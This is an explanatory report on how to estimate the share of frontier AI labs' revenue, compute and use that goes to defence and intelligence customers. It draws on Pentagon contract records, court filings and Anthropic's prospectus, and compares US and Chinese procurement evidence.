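# Estimating the Share of Frontier AI Activity That Runs Through National-Security Channels

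## Frontier AI companies and their national-security customers

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The four American labs that matter most for defence are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. They sell mostly to businesses and the public, but soldiers, intelligence analysts and weapons scientists use their models too.

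A national-security channel is any route by which a lab's models, staff or computing power serve a defence or intelligence body, directly or through another company. The share is the fraction of a quantity, such as revenue, that runs through these channels for a stated company and period. A lab that took in $100 last year, $2 of it from the Pentagon, had a revenue share of 2%. The same calculation works for computing power, staff and model versions, and the four shares can differ a good deal. For example, a lab might build a special model for intelligence agencies that earns it very little.

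### Who buys

The largest customer is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its main buyer of frontier models has been the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to spread data tools and AI through the department. In July 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with all four labs to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. The CDAO's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) also lists ways the department already gave its people access to generative models. For example, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) and the Joint Staff could use an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage.

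The Army, Navy, Air Force and the other services have also adopted tools of their own to varying degrees, for jobs ranging from technical support to finding files (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

Less is public about the intelligence agencies' use of frontier AI. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos model in the spring of 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Neither the amount of that use nor the payment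 for it is public.

A count of Pentagon contracts alone would miss one customer, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which belongs to the Department of Energy. The Air Force and Navy operate the country's nuclear weapons, but this civilian department is responsible for designing and maintaining the warheads, and the NNSA oversees the weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that in 2024 the company became the first frontier lab to work with the department on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. The clearest sign of a working relationship is that the NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders in March 2026.

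### Four routes from a lab to a user

The simplest route is a direct contract, like the CDAO agreements, but contract dates are a poor guide to when use began. Anthropic describes its July 2025 agreement as its first direct one with the CDAO, yet defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. A count of CDAO contracts would miss this earlier use.

A second route runs through a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, and they operate separate facilities, often called classified regions, for data that must be kept off the public internet. A lab can place its model there for an agency to use through its existing cloud account. Typically the agency pays the cloud company, which passes part of the money to the lab. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX,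 Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chip maker Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection. TechSpot pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle both build models and supply the computing environments in which models run. The list therefore includes both labs and companies that distribute labs' models. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight were still settling details on the day of the announcement. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, if anything.

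Contractors provide a third route by building a lab's model into their own software. The best documented case is Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Other defence contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or that their engineers wrote with its help. Products written with Claude's help are very hard to count because the finished product may not show which model was used.

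The fourth route is a government-wide purchasing schedule. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates terms once, and agencies across the federal government can order on them. In 2025 it added Claude and other AI products to its list of approved vendors and announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government. GSA cancelled that agreement in early 2026, but the schedule still makes the national-security share hard to estimate. An Army unit and a housing regulator can order from the same list, so an estimator needs to know which agency placed an order before counting it as national-security business.

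These routes overlap. Palantir's version of Claude ran on Amazon's cloud, so adding sales through Palantir to sales through Amazon's classified cloud could count the same use twice.

### One request, from the analyst to the model

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting. It gathers drone video, satellite images and other reports onto one map and lets officers choose targets and order strikes from the same screen. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and describes the system as of the first half of 2026, when Claude still powered Maven's language functions but the Pentagon had already ordered Claude's removal.

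Suppose an analyst wants to know which of forty field reports mention a particular bridge. She uploads them to Threads, a Maven tool for asking questions about a user's own documents, and types her question in ordinary English. Threads is part of AIP, the Palantir layer that connects Maven to language models. Palantir's commercial customers can pick from a catalogue of models, but the choice on classified networks was far narrower, and AIP sent such questions to Claude. Under the 2024 arrangement, Claude ran on Amazon's SageMaker service, inside an environment that Palantir had accredited for secret data. Claude wrote its answers there, and AIP returned them to the analyst.

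The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role in such deployments ends once it supplies the model, and that it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or switch it off afterwards. Even Anthropic therefore has no direct count of the requests its model answers on these systems.

Money flows from the Pentagon towards Anthropic, but outsiders can trace only the first payment. The Pentagon's CDAO paid Palantir for the Maven licences, and Palantir then had to cover the cost of the model and the Amazon computers. It may have paid Anthropic directly or bought the use of Claude from Amazon, which would then have paid Anthropic. The companies' announcement fits either arrangement and gives no prices. An unknown share of the Pentagon's Maven spending reached Anthropic, probably a small one, since the licences also pay for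 the map, the data connections and Palantir's engineers.

### The terms for money and machines

A government contract can be measured by its ceiling, its obligations or its outlays. The ceiling is the most the government may spend under the contract, with no promise to spend it. Each of the CDAO's 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million. An obligation is money the government has legally committed, and an outlay is money it has paid. If the CDAO had ordered $30 million of work under one of those agreements and had so far paid the lab $12 million for finished work (both figures are invented), the obligation would be $30 million and the outlay $12 million. A revenue share calculated from the ceiling would then be more than sixteen times as large as one calculated from the outlay.

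An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract that falls outside most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon uses it mainly for prototypes, where nobody can specify the finished product in advance. Anthropic says that under its CDAO agreement it would help find uses for AI and eventually design a prototype service, which is the kind of work these agreements are meant for.

An impact level is the Pentagon's rating of how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, level 6 covers secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its personnel access to commercial models, is unclassified, while the May 2026 agreements concern levels 6 and 7. The rating matters for estimates because the labs reached the classified levels at different times.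 In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* described Claude as the first model on the classified networks and said the other three labs' models were in use only in unclassified settings.

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, measured in chips, chip-hours or megawatts of electricity. A lab that keeps 10,000 chips busy for a day uses 240,000 chip-hours. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The analyst's question about the bridge used a little inference but no training, which had happened months earlier. If that training produced a general model, the same training also serves every civilian customer.

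### Why anyone wants the number

Governments have begun to write rules for AI, but the rules often don't cover national-security work. The share of a lab's activity that runs through national-security channels therefore roughly indicates how much of its work may lie outside civilian oversight.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that companies or governments supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, and *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, specifies that the organisation can be public or private, so private labs can benefit from it too.

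The word "exclusively" limits the gap. On a plain reading, the Act still covers a general model that a lab sells to both a bank and a defence ministry, whereas a version built and supplied only for the ministry could fall outside it. Verfassungsblog's legal commentary *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exception may be narrower in practice because national security is hard to distinguish from public security and other laws still apply. A tool that police use against terrorism could plausibly belong to either category.

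The United States separates national-security AI from other federal AI by the computer system it is part of. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set minimum safeguards for federal agencies whose AI could seriously affect people. The memo exempts any AI that serves as part of a national security system. Such systems include those used for intelligence activities, the command of military forces and equipment that forms part of a weapon. Agencies cannot apply the label at will, because federal law defines and limits the grounds for it, as OMB (2024) had earlier stressed.

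A second rule has a different boundary. Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the whole Department of Defense and all the intelligence agencies, whatever the system. The memo also relies on a legal definition of "agency" that leaves out government-owned laboratories run by contractors, including those engaged in defence research, and the inventory guidance uses the same definition. That description fits the nuclear-weapons laboratories. Applied to four invented cases, the texts give these results:

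| Use of a lab's model | Do the 2025 safeguards apply? | Must the inventory list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs relies on it to decide benefit claims | Yes | Yes |
| A Pentagon clerk drafts a letter on an unclassified network | No, because the letter has no serious effect on anyone | No |
| A military analyst questions Maven | No | No |
| A physicist at a contractor-run weapons laboratory checks a calculation | Apparently not, on the definition of "agency" | Apparently not |

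A good deal of the Pentagon's use of AI is probably office work like that in the second row. The safeguards don't apply to the clerk's letter because little is at stake, and they wouldn't apply to a letter drafted at a civilian department either. If the same office used AI in a way that could seriously affect people, the safeguards would apply, unless the network counted as a national security system. A high national-security share would therefore overstate how much work the national-security exemption removes from the safeguards. AI inside national security systems still falls under other policies, which the security agencies set for themselves. Vought's memo refers agencies to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, among others.

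Estimating the share also matters because, as it grows, a lab's own safety staff can monitor a smaller portion of the lab's output. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful use and sometimes step in. On Claude Gov, its line of models for national-security users, a limited monitor records risk scores but cannot block anything, and the company cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy still applies as a contract term, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

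The official records that might supply a figure have gaps in the same places. The AI inventory omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies by design, and its entries describe uses of AI but do not record spending or volume. Congress has had trouble getting more information. In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat and a critic of the Pentagon's AI policy, complained that the department had given no details of the May agreements except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She noted that the department's chief evidence of success was that more than 1.3 million personnel had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Calculating a share would also require the number of prompts that the same companies' models answered for everyone else in those months.

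## Deciding what counts before measuring

The share is S = N / D, where N is the national-security part of a quantity and D is the whole. An estimator should define N, D and the period before collecting any figures, so that N and D cover the same company, activity and months. They are easy to mismatch because N usually comes from government records and D from the companies or the press.

In a fast-growing industry, mismatched time periods cause the most trouble. Suppose a lab earned $20 billion last year, including $100 million from the Pentagon, so the Pentagon's share was 0.5%. If the lab took in $3 billion in December, its annual run rate was twelve times that, or $36 billion, and dividing the same $100 million by the run rate gives a share of 0.28%. The US government's fiscal year causes a smaller mismatch, because it begins in October and many companies start theirs in January.

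N and D should cover the same company, which matters most when a lab belongs to a larger group. xAI's parent, SpaceX, also launches satellites for the Pentagon. An estimate for xAI alone should leave the launch contracts out of N and the rest of SpaceX's revenue out of D, while an estimate for SpaceX should include both. The closest precedent is the database of arms companies that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) created in 1989. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, a company's total revenue includes that of its domestic and foreign subsidiaries and is reported for the company's own financial year.

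The numerator and denominator also have to measure the same activity. Anyone counting prompts from Pentagon staff should divide by prompts from all users, not by the lab's total chip-hours, which also include training.

### Whose purchases count

Counting only defence and intelligence customers makes sense if the aim is to see how much of a lab's work may lie outside civilian oversight. The reasons for counting all government customers are mostly practical. A lab may publish a single figure for its government business, and any agency can order through the GSA's purchasing schedule. The all-government share is also an upper limit on the national-security share if both cover the same governments and sales routes.

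SIPRI applies a second test, to the product, counting as "arms revenues" only goods and services designed specifically for military purposes and excluding general-purpose goods such as office computers. Under that test, N would probably exclude a Pentagon clerk's letter drafted on GenAI.mil, but it would include work by a model adapted for classified intelligence. This definition is reasonable for tanks but works badly for language models, because the same model can draft the letter and summarise targeting reports. Counting by customer avoids judging each use, but it gives a higher result than SIPRI's test would, so a lab's share is not directly comparable with SIPRI's figures for arms makers. SIPRI describes its definition as a guideline that is difficult to apply and notes that no generally agreed standard exists.

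Direct sales are easier to document than pass-through sales. The government is responsible for the accuracy of its records of direct contracts, whereas contractors report their own subcontracts with little oversight, according to *Research Subcontract Award Data*, documentation from the procurement-data company GovTribe. But a count of direct sales alone would miss the analyst who put her question to Claude through Maven, and that kind of use is much of what people want to know about.

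Allied governments raise a similar problem. US sales are better documented publicly and fall under American rules, but a model used by a British or Australian intelligence agency may be just as far from civilian oversight. SIPRI includes exports in arms revenues but warns that the totals are impossible to interpret exactly without the split between domestic and export sales. It makes sense to include allies in the broader count and show them on a separate line.

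### The unit and the period

Someone judging one lab's incentives needs that lab's share. A regulator may care more about the whole industry's share, which is the sum of every lab's N divided by the sum of every lab's D. Averaging the labs' percentages gives a different answer. If one lab earns $250 million of its $20 billion revenue from national security (1.25%) and a small one earns $50 million of its $1 billion (5%), their combined share is about 1.4%, but the average of their percentages is about 3.1%.

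Payments are the best-documented measure, but they may not track use, because a lab might give an agency its models almost free to win later business. Compute is closer to the amount of work the models do, but outsiders rarely see it. Counting staff would include a team that spends a year adapting a model for classified networks, which might barely register in revenue or chip-hours. Counting model versions would reveal separate products that civilian rules may not cover, but it gives a version with ten users the same weight as one with a million.

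A yearly average and a monthly peak can also differ widely. If a lab answers the same number of requests every month, and defence users account for 2% of them for eleven months and 14% in the twelfth because of a war, the yearly average is 3%. The average is better for comparing labs, because one unusual month doesn't distort it much. The peak matters more to someone asking whether civilian customers would lose service in a crisis.

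### The strict and broad counts

A strict count includes only direct, documented work for defence and intelligence bodies. A broad count adds sales through intermediaries, nuclear-weapons and other security work in civilian departments, and work for allied governments. An estimator should give both, because the strict count has better evidence but will usually be too low, while the broad count is closer to what the estimate is meant to measure but requires more guesswork.

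Suppose the invented lab, with its $20 billion of revenue and $100 million of direct defence sales, also received $150 million for model use that a contractor resold to the Pentagon, and $200 million from civilian agencies.

| What N includes | N | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct defence sales (the strict count) | $100 million | 0.5% |
| The same, plus sales through the contractor | $250 million | 1.25% |
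| The same, plus all sales to civilian agencies | $450 million | 2.25% |

The answer moves from 0.5% to 2.25% although the lab's business is the same in every row. The last row is an all-government share, and it equals the broad count only if every civilian agency bought the models for security work. If $40 million of the $200 million came from the nuclear-weapons agency and the rest from benefits offices and the like, the broad count would be $290 million, or 1.45%. If outsiders couldn't tell how the $200 million divides, they would know only that the broad count lies between 1.25% and 2.25%. (The lab has no allied customers, which keeps the example simple.)

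### Counting each dollar once

The $150 million in the example is what reached the lab. The contractor's contract would be larger, say $1 billion, because, like the Maven licences, it covers much besides the model. Crediting the whole contract to the lab would raise N to $1.1 billion and the share to 5.5%, more than four times the correct 1.25%. The rule is to count money once, when it enters the lab's accounts.

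Longer chains can add to this error. If the money also passes through a cloud company, as it may have done with Maven, up to three records may describe the same $150 million. Official databases also contain duplicates. After GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined subaward records for federal grants, the General Services Administration issued tips for avoiding duplicate entries. In an industry-wide estimate, D may also count revenue twice, since a sale of one lab's model through another lab's cloud may appear in both companies' revenue.

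In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over about six months of 2025 in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for tools based on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts. They report that one of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computing equipment built mainly on Huawei chips. It would be wrong to credit that contract to DeepSeek, which publishes its models for anyone to download and may have received nothing. Its models would still be in military use, so a zero share of revenue does not imply a zero share of inference.

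### Missing figures

A sale may have taken place even if the records don't show it. Auditors found that 25 executive agencies had reported no data for fiscal 2022 to USAspending.gov, the US government's public website for federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tracking Federal Awards*. An estimator who entered a zero for each missing record would lower every estimated share and hide the reason. It is better to report a lower bound that includes only what the evidence establishes and an upper bound that includes everything the evidence allows.

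Suppose that the invented lab's $150 million is secret and outsiders know only that the contractor received $1 billion. The lower bound is the direct sales alone, or 0.5%. The upper bound adds the whole contract and comes to 5.5%, assuming that the contractor did not pay the lab more than it received. Counting the whole contract was a mistake in an estimate, but it is valid for an upper bound. An estimator may reasonably guess that the truth lies near the bottom of the range, since the contractor also has to pay its engineers, but should explain the guess and still report the range. SIPRI sometimes makes a similar estimate for arms makers that publish no defence figure, using contract awards, current programmes and remarks by company officials.

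Contract terms can be treated the same way. The amount the government has paid is a lower bound and the contract ceiling is an upper bound, provided that both cover the same period. When D is also uncertain, the lowest share is the smallest N divided by the largest D, and the highest is the largest N divided by the smallest D. If N is between $100 million and $250 million and D is between $18 billion and $22 billion, the share is between about 0.45% and 1.4%.

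Counting undisclosed contract values as zero can make the average contract look much smaller than it is. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Only 2,090 of them stated a value, for a total of $535.5 million. Dividing that total by all 2,857 notices, which counts the other 767 contracts as zero, gives an average of about $187,000. Dividing by the 2,090 gives about $256,000. The study leaves notices without values out of its averages, which is right for an average but doesn't correct the total. If the contracts without values were typical, the total would be about $730 million (this report calculated that figure and both averages). The total could be higher still,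 because the contracts without a stated value may be the larger ones.

### Which countries the method fits

The method works best for American companies because an estimator can check several independent kinds of evidence against one another: federal contract records, court filings, the labs' own statements and detailed press reporting on their revenue. SIPRI's evidence also varied by country. It left out companies in China, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe when it created its database, and its data on some Chinese companies begin only in 2015.

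For Chinese developers, the main public evidence is procurement notices, which are good evidence of what the military wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments. Some notices also name the developer. One from July 2026 specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and asked for support for "intelligent attack", according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), an Indian news agency's account of a report by two US congressional committees. A notice from October 2024 called for models from another developer, Zhipu, on a military office network.

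Whether the military then used the models is a separate question, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a similar limit for hardware. An analysis of more than 3,800 tenders found 540 requests for specific chip models, but the records don't indicate whether the export-controlled ones ever arrived. The public record is also incomplete, because neither CSET study includes classified documents, and hard to check, because the requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online. In an October 2025 story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but it could not verify all those that Jamestown had seen.

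Even a complete set of notices would supply only part of N, because the notices don't contain a developer's total revenue or compute. Total use is also hard to establish for models that anyone can download. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), one of the two committees, found that Chinese models of this kind are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

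Chinese corporate ownership makes it even harder to match N to the right company. iFlytek Digital won 20 of the AI-related contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its stake to a group ultimately owned by iFlytek executives. Those 20 contracts belong in iFlytek's N only if its D still includes the former subsidiary's revenue. For now, numerical shares are feasible only for the American labs, and the Chinese notices are more useful as evidence of demand.

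## Estimating the share of revenue from contracts and filings

For the American labs, federal contract records supply parts of N, the national-security revenue. Company filings supply D, the total revenue, and sometimes put a limit on N. The contract records omit much of the Pentagon's AI spending, so an empty search result is weak evidence until the estimator knows why it might be empty.

### Searching the contract records

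USAspending lets anyone search federal awards by recipient, agency and date. An estimator could search for OpenAI's awards from the Department of Defense and add up their obligations and outlays. A separate search covers subawards, which are payments from a main contractor to another company for part of the work. A payment from Palantir to Anthropic would appear there if Palantir had reported it as a subaward.

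Labs often sign contracts through subsidiaries, so a search for the familiar name can miss them. OpenAI signs its defence agreements as OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and Google signs as Google Public Sector LLC. The agreement that appears to be xAI's doesn't mention xAI. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract records, lists it under AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The link to xAI is an inference from the other three agreements, which belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The CDAO announced agreements with four labs, and the four agreements have consecutive numbers.

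The Pentagon also publishes a notice every working day of new contracts worth $7.5 million or more. A notice usually gives the recipient, the total value, the amount obligated on signing and an expected completion date. These notices are the quickest way to learn of a large award, but they describe the contract only as it stood at signing and omit smaller awards. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson could find only one earlier discussion of it by a human author, a LinkedIn post from a procurement-data company.

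Prototype agreements leave the most obvious gap because, as Poulson explains, agencies don't have to disclose other transaction agreements on USAspending. A search there could miss all four of the CDAO's 2025 agreements and the Cyber Command one. They appeared in the Federal Procurement Data System, an older government database, but in late February 2026 its website began redirecting visitors to another federal site, SAM.gov, which requires an account. Copies on commercial sites like HigherGov are easier to read, though some are many months out of date.

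Sales through resellers are harder to trace. The federal rule on reporting subcontracts excludes long-term supply arrangements whose cost a contractor spreads across its whole business, and a Palantir licence for Claude could well be one. Subaward records can also be fake. Poulson found two $1 subawards to OpenAI that a security researcher had planted to demonstrate a flaw in the system. Some years earlier, he had found a fake $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself. An estimator who finds a large subaward to a lab should look for a second source before counting it.

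Agencies don't publish classified awards, and they can withdraw records they have already published. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. One was a $142 million contract with the staffing company ECS Federal under Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System. A defence official justified the deletions by citing national-security exceptions in the procurement rules. Saving a copy of every record on the day of the search protects against later deletions.

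### The 2025 agreements: $200 million or $2 million

The Pentagon's contract notices describe each of the CDAO's four agreements as a "fixed amount" award with a "value" of $200 million. That value is a ceiling, not the price. According to the same notices, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1% of the ceiling.

| Lab | Start of agreement | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Total obligated | Record last changed |
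|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase, inferred) | 15 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

The four ceilings total $800 million, and the recorded obligations total just under $8 million. The records for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from a month after signing, so they may not include later payments. OpenAI's record is more useful because it covers more than nine months of the agreement. By the end of March 2026, according to HigherGov, the Pentagon had extended the agreement from June 2026 to June 2027 and added one dollar.

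HigherGov also lists about $2 million as the most each agreement could be worth and marks it as fully funded. The Pentagon itself announced a figure a hundred times higher, $200 million. Most likely, the database records only the work the Pentagon has funded so far, while the $200 million is the limit on what it may add. It is therefore safest to use $2 million as the lower bound and $200 million as the upper bound. None of these records includes outlays, so even the $2 million is money committed rather than paid.

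Converting the ceiling into an annual figure requires the contract's length, which also differs between sources. The contract notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, about a year after the work began, but the records now run to the summer of 2027. Over two years, the ceiling is $100 million a year. Assuming one year instead would double the estimated share.

### What the contract papers add

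In September 2026 The Intercept, an American news site, published the first results of a lawsuit to obtain the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the four original agreements and later amendments. The documents confirm that each deal is worth up to $200 million. They give more detail about the work than the money, including how closely the companies' engineers would cooperate with the department.

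According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI gained permission to run its services on the classified networks through an update to its existing agreement, signed on 27 February 2026, and not through a separate contract with its own price. The federal record changed a month later but still showed a total of about $2 million. The update may have come with no new money, or the Pentagon may have been paying for classified use through a cloud provider, or it may have kept the sum out of public records. The evidence doesn't settle which, so the lower bound stays the same.

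Documents released by court order still need checking. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that one of the OpenAI documents was the signed contract, then withdrew that and later said the document was not the final version. OpenAI says it was an early draft. The dispute is about a clause on how often the model may refuse requests, but a price in the same document would be just as doubtful.

The Pentagon published no value for the May 2026 agreements with eight companies. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI's public account of its classified deal, describes limits on surveillance and a planned working group of labs, cloud providers and officials, but gives no price. If the other labs' deals were also amendments to their 2025 agreements, the old ceilings would cover them, but The Intercept was still waiting for those documents in September. Until they appear, an estimator should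 record the May agreements as real business of unknown value.

### Anthropic's share

Of the four labs, only Anthropic has public documents that allow a reasonably full calculation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, became available on 26 October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, a newspaper summary, Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

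Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. The company added accounts up to 30 September in an amendment on 2 November. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, reports that customers spending at least $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74%, of revenue over the twelve months to 30 September, which implies total revenue of about $35.3 billion. That total includes the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $3.43 billion in the second half of 2025, and because it was growing quickly, more than half of that must have come in the last quarter. Subtracting between $1.7 billion and $3.4 billion leaves $32 billion to $34 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

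The simplest estimate spreads the $200 million ceiling evenly over two years, which gives $100 million a year, or 2.2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. For the first nine months of 2026, the estimate is $75 million, or about 0.2% of $33 billion in revenue. The same $100 million would have been 26% of revenue in 2024. These differences come entirely from growth in sales to other customers.

Even these figures are too high as estimates of what the Pentagon paid under the agreement. The agreement began in mid-July 2025, so spending at an even rate would have come to only about $47 million that year, or 1.0% of revenue. Fortune (2026) reported on 28 February that the contract had been cancelled, which leaves about two months of 2026. Two months at the ceiling rate is roughly $16 million, or 0.05% of nine-month revenue. The recorded obligation of $2 million is 0.04% of 2025 revenue.

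The prospectus also limits the share directly. *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV Profit, reports that contracts with government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. If "annual" refers to 2025, the agencies paid less than $46 million, and the 2.2% estimate is more than double the maximum. The limit includes civilian agencies, so the defence share is smaller still. But it probably leaves out the Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir or Amazon, because Anthropic's contract in those cases is with the company. The 1% is therefore a good upper bound for the strict count but not for the broad one.

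### Why the 10% customer limit is weak

According to Financial Express, no single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to 30 September 2026. US accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer for this purpose, so all direct federal purchases should have totaled less than about $3.3 billion. This limit is very loose, because the government had been trying to stop using Claude since February.

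The five largest customers together made up about 25% of revenue, so no customer outside the top five can have exceeded about 5%. The government is very unlikely to have been among the top five after the president told federal agencies to drop Claude. If it wasn't, its direct purchases were at most about 5% of revenue, which is consistent with the 1% figure but doesn't refine it.

Sales through cloud companies weaken the limit. Anthropic's cloud partners, Amazon and Google, handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% between January and September 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. If neither partner exceeds 10% of revenue, Anthropic must credit most of these sales to someone else, presumably the businesses that use Claude through the clouds. For a question typed into Maven, that business would probably be Palantir.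 The Pentagon could in principle buy Claude through Palantir, Amazon and a dozen other contractors, each well under 10%, and the disclosure would put no limit on the total.

The true amount is surely far smaller than this gap allows, because ordinary companies spend so much on Claude. But that conclusion depends on knowing who else buys Claude, and the 10% rule adds very little support for it.

### The revenue Anthropic said was at risk

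In March 2026, Anthropic sued to stop the Pentagon from blacklisting it, and its executives told the court how much revenue it could lose. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said the company projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Department of Defense work alone might be at risk, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) tied to existing and expected defence contracts.

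"Hundreds of millions" could mean anything from $200 million to about $900 million. Fortune had reported days earlier that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026, the natural denominator at the time, but that figure was out of date almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that the run rate had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $19 billion by 3 March. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's roughly $17 billion, the year's total will be about $50 billion.

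| Revenue at risk | Share of the $18 billion then expected | Share of $33 billion earned by September | Share of $50 billion for the full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| $200 million | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| $900 million | 5.0% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The percentages in the September column are too high because they are calculated by dividing a full year's projected loss by nine months of revenue. The full-year column is the fairer comparison, and there the defence business Anthropic had planned is between 0.4% and 1.8% of its revenue.

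The statement deserves some trust because a finance chief knows the company's books and misleading a court is risky. But the projection may be too high, because Anthropic was trying to show serious harm and may have included contracts it had not yet signed, as Ramasamy's figure explicitly does. The statement also describes revenue that Anthropic might have earned without the dispute, some of which never arrived because the government began removing Claude.

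The court figures suggest that the CDAO agreement was only part of the business. Ramasamy's $150 million a year is 50% more than the agreement's ceiling spread over two years. Unless the Pentagon meant to spend the ceiling much faster, the rest must have come from other contracts, or from ones that Anthropic hoped to win. Part of it could have been sales through Palantir, which would also help to reconcile the court figures with the prospectus. Growth could also explain the difference. Ramasamy said that the public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, but one or two large orders can cause a jump like that in a single month, so it is a weak basis for a yearly forecast.

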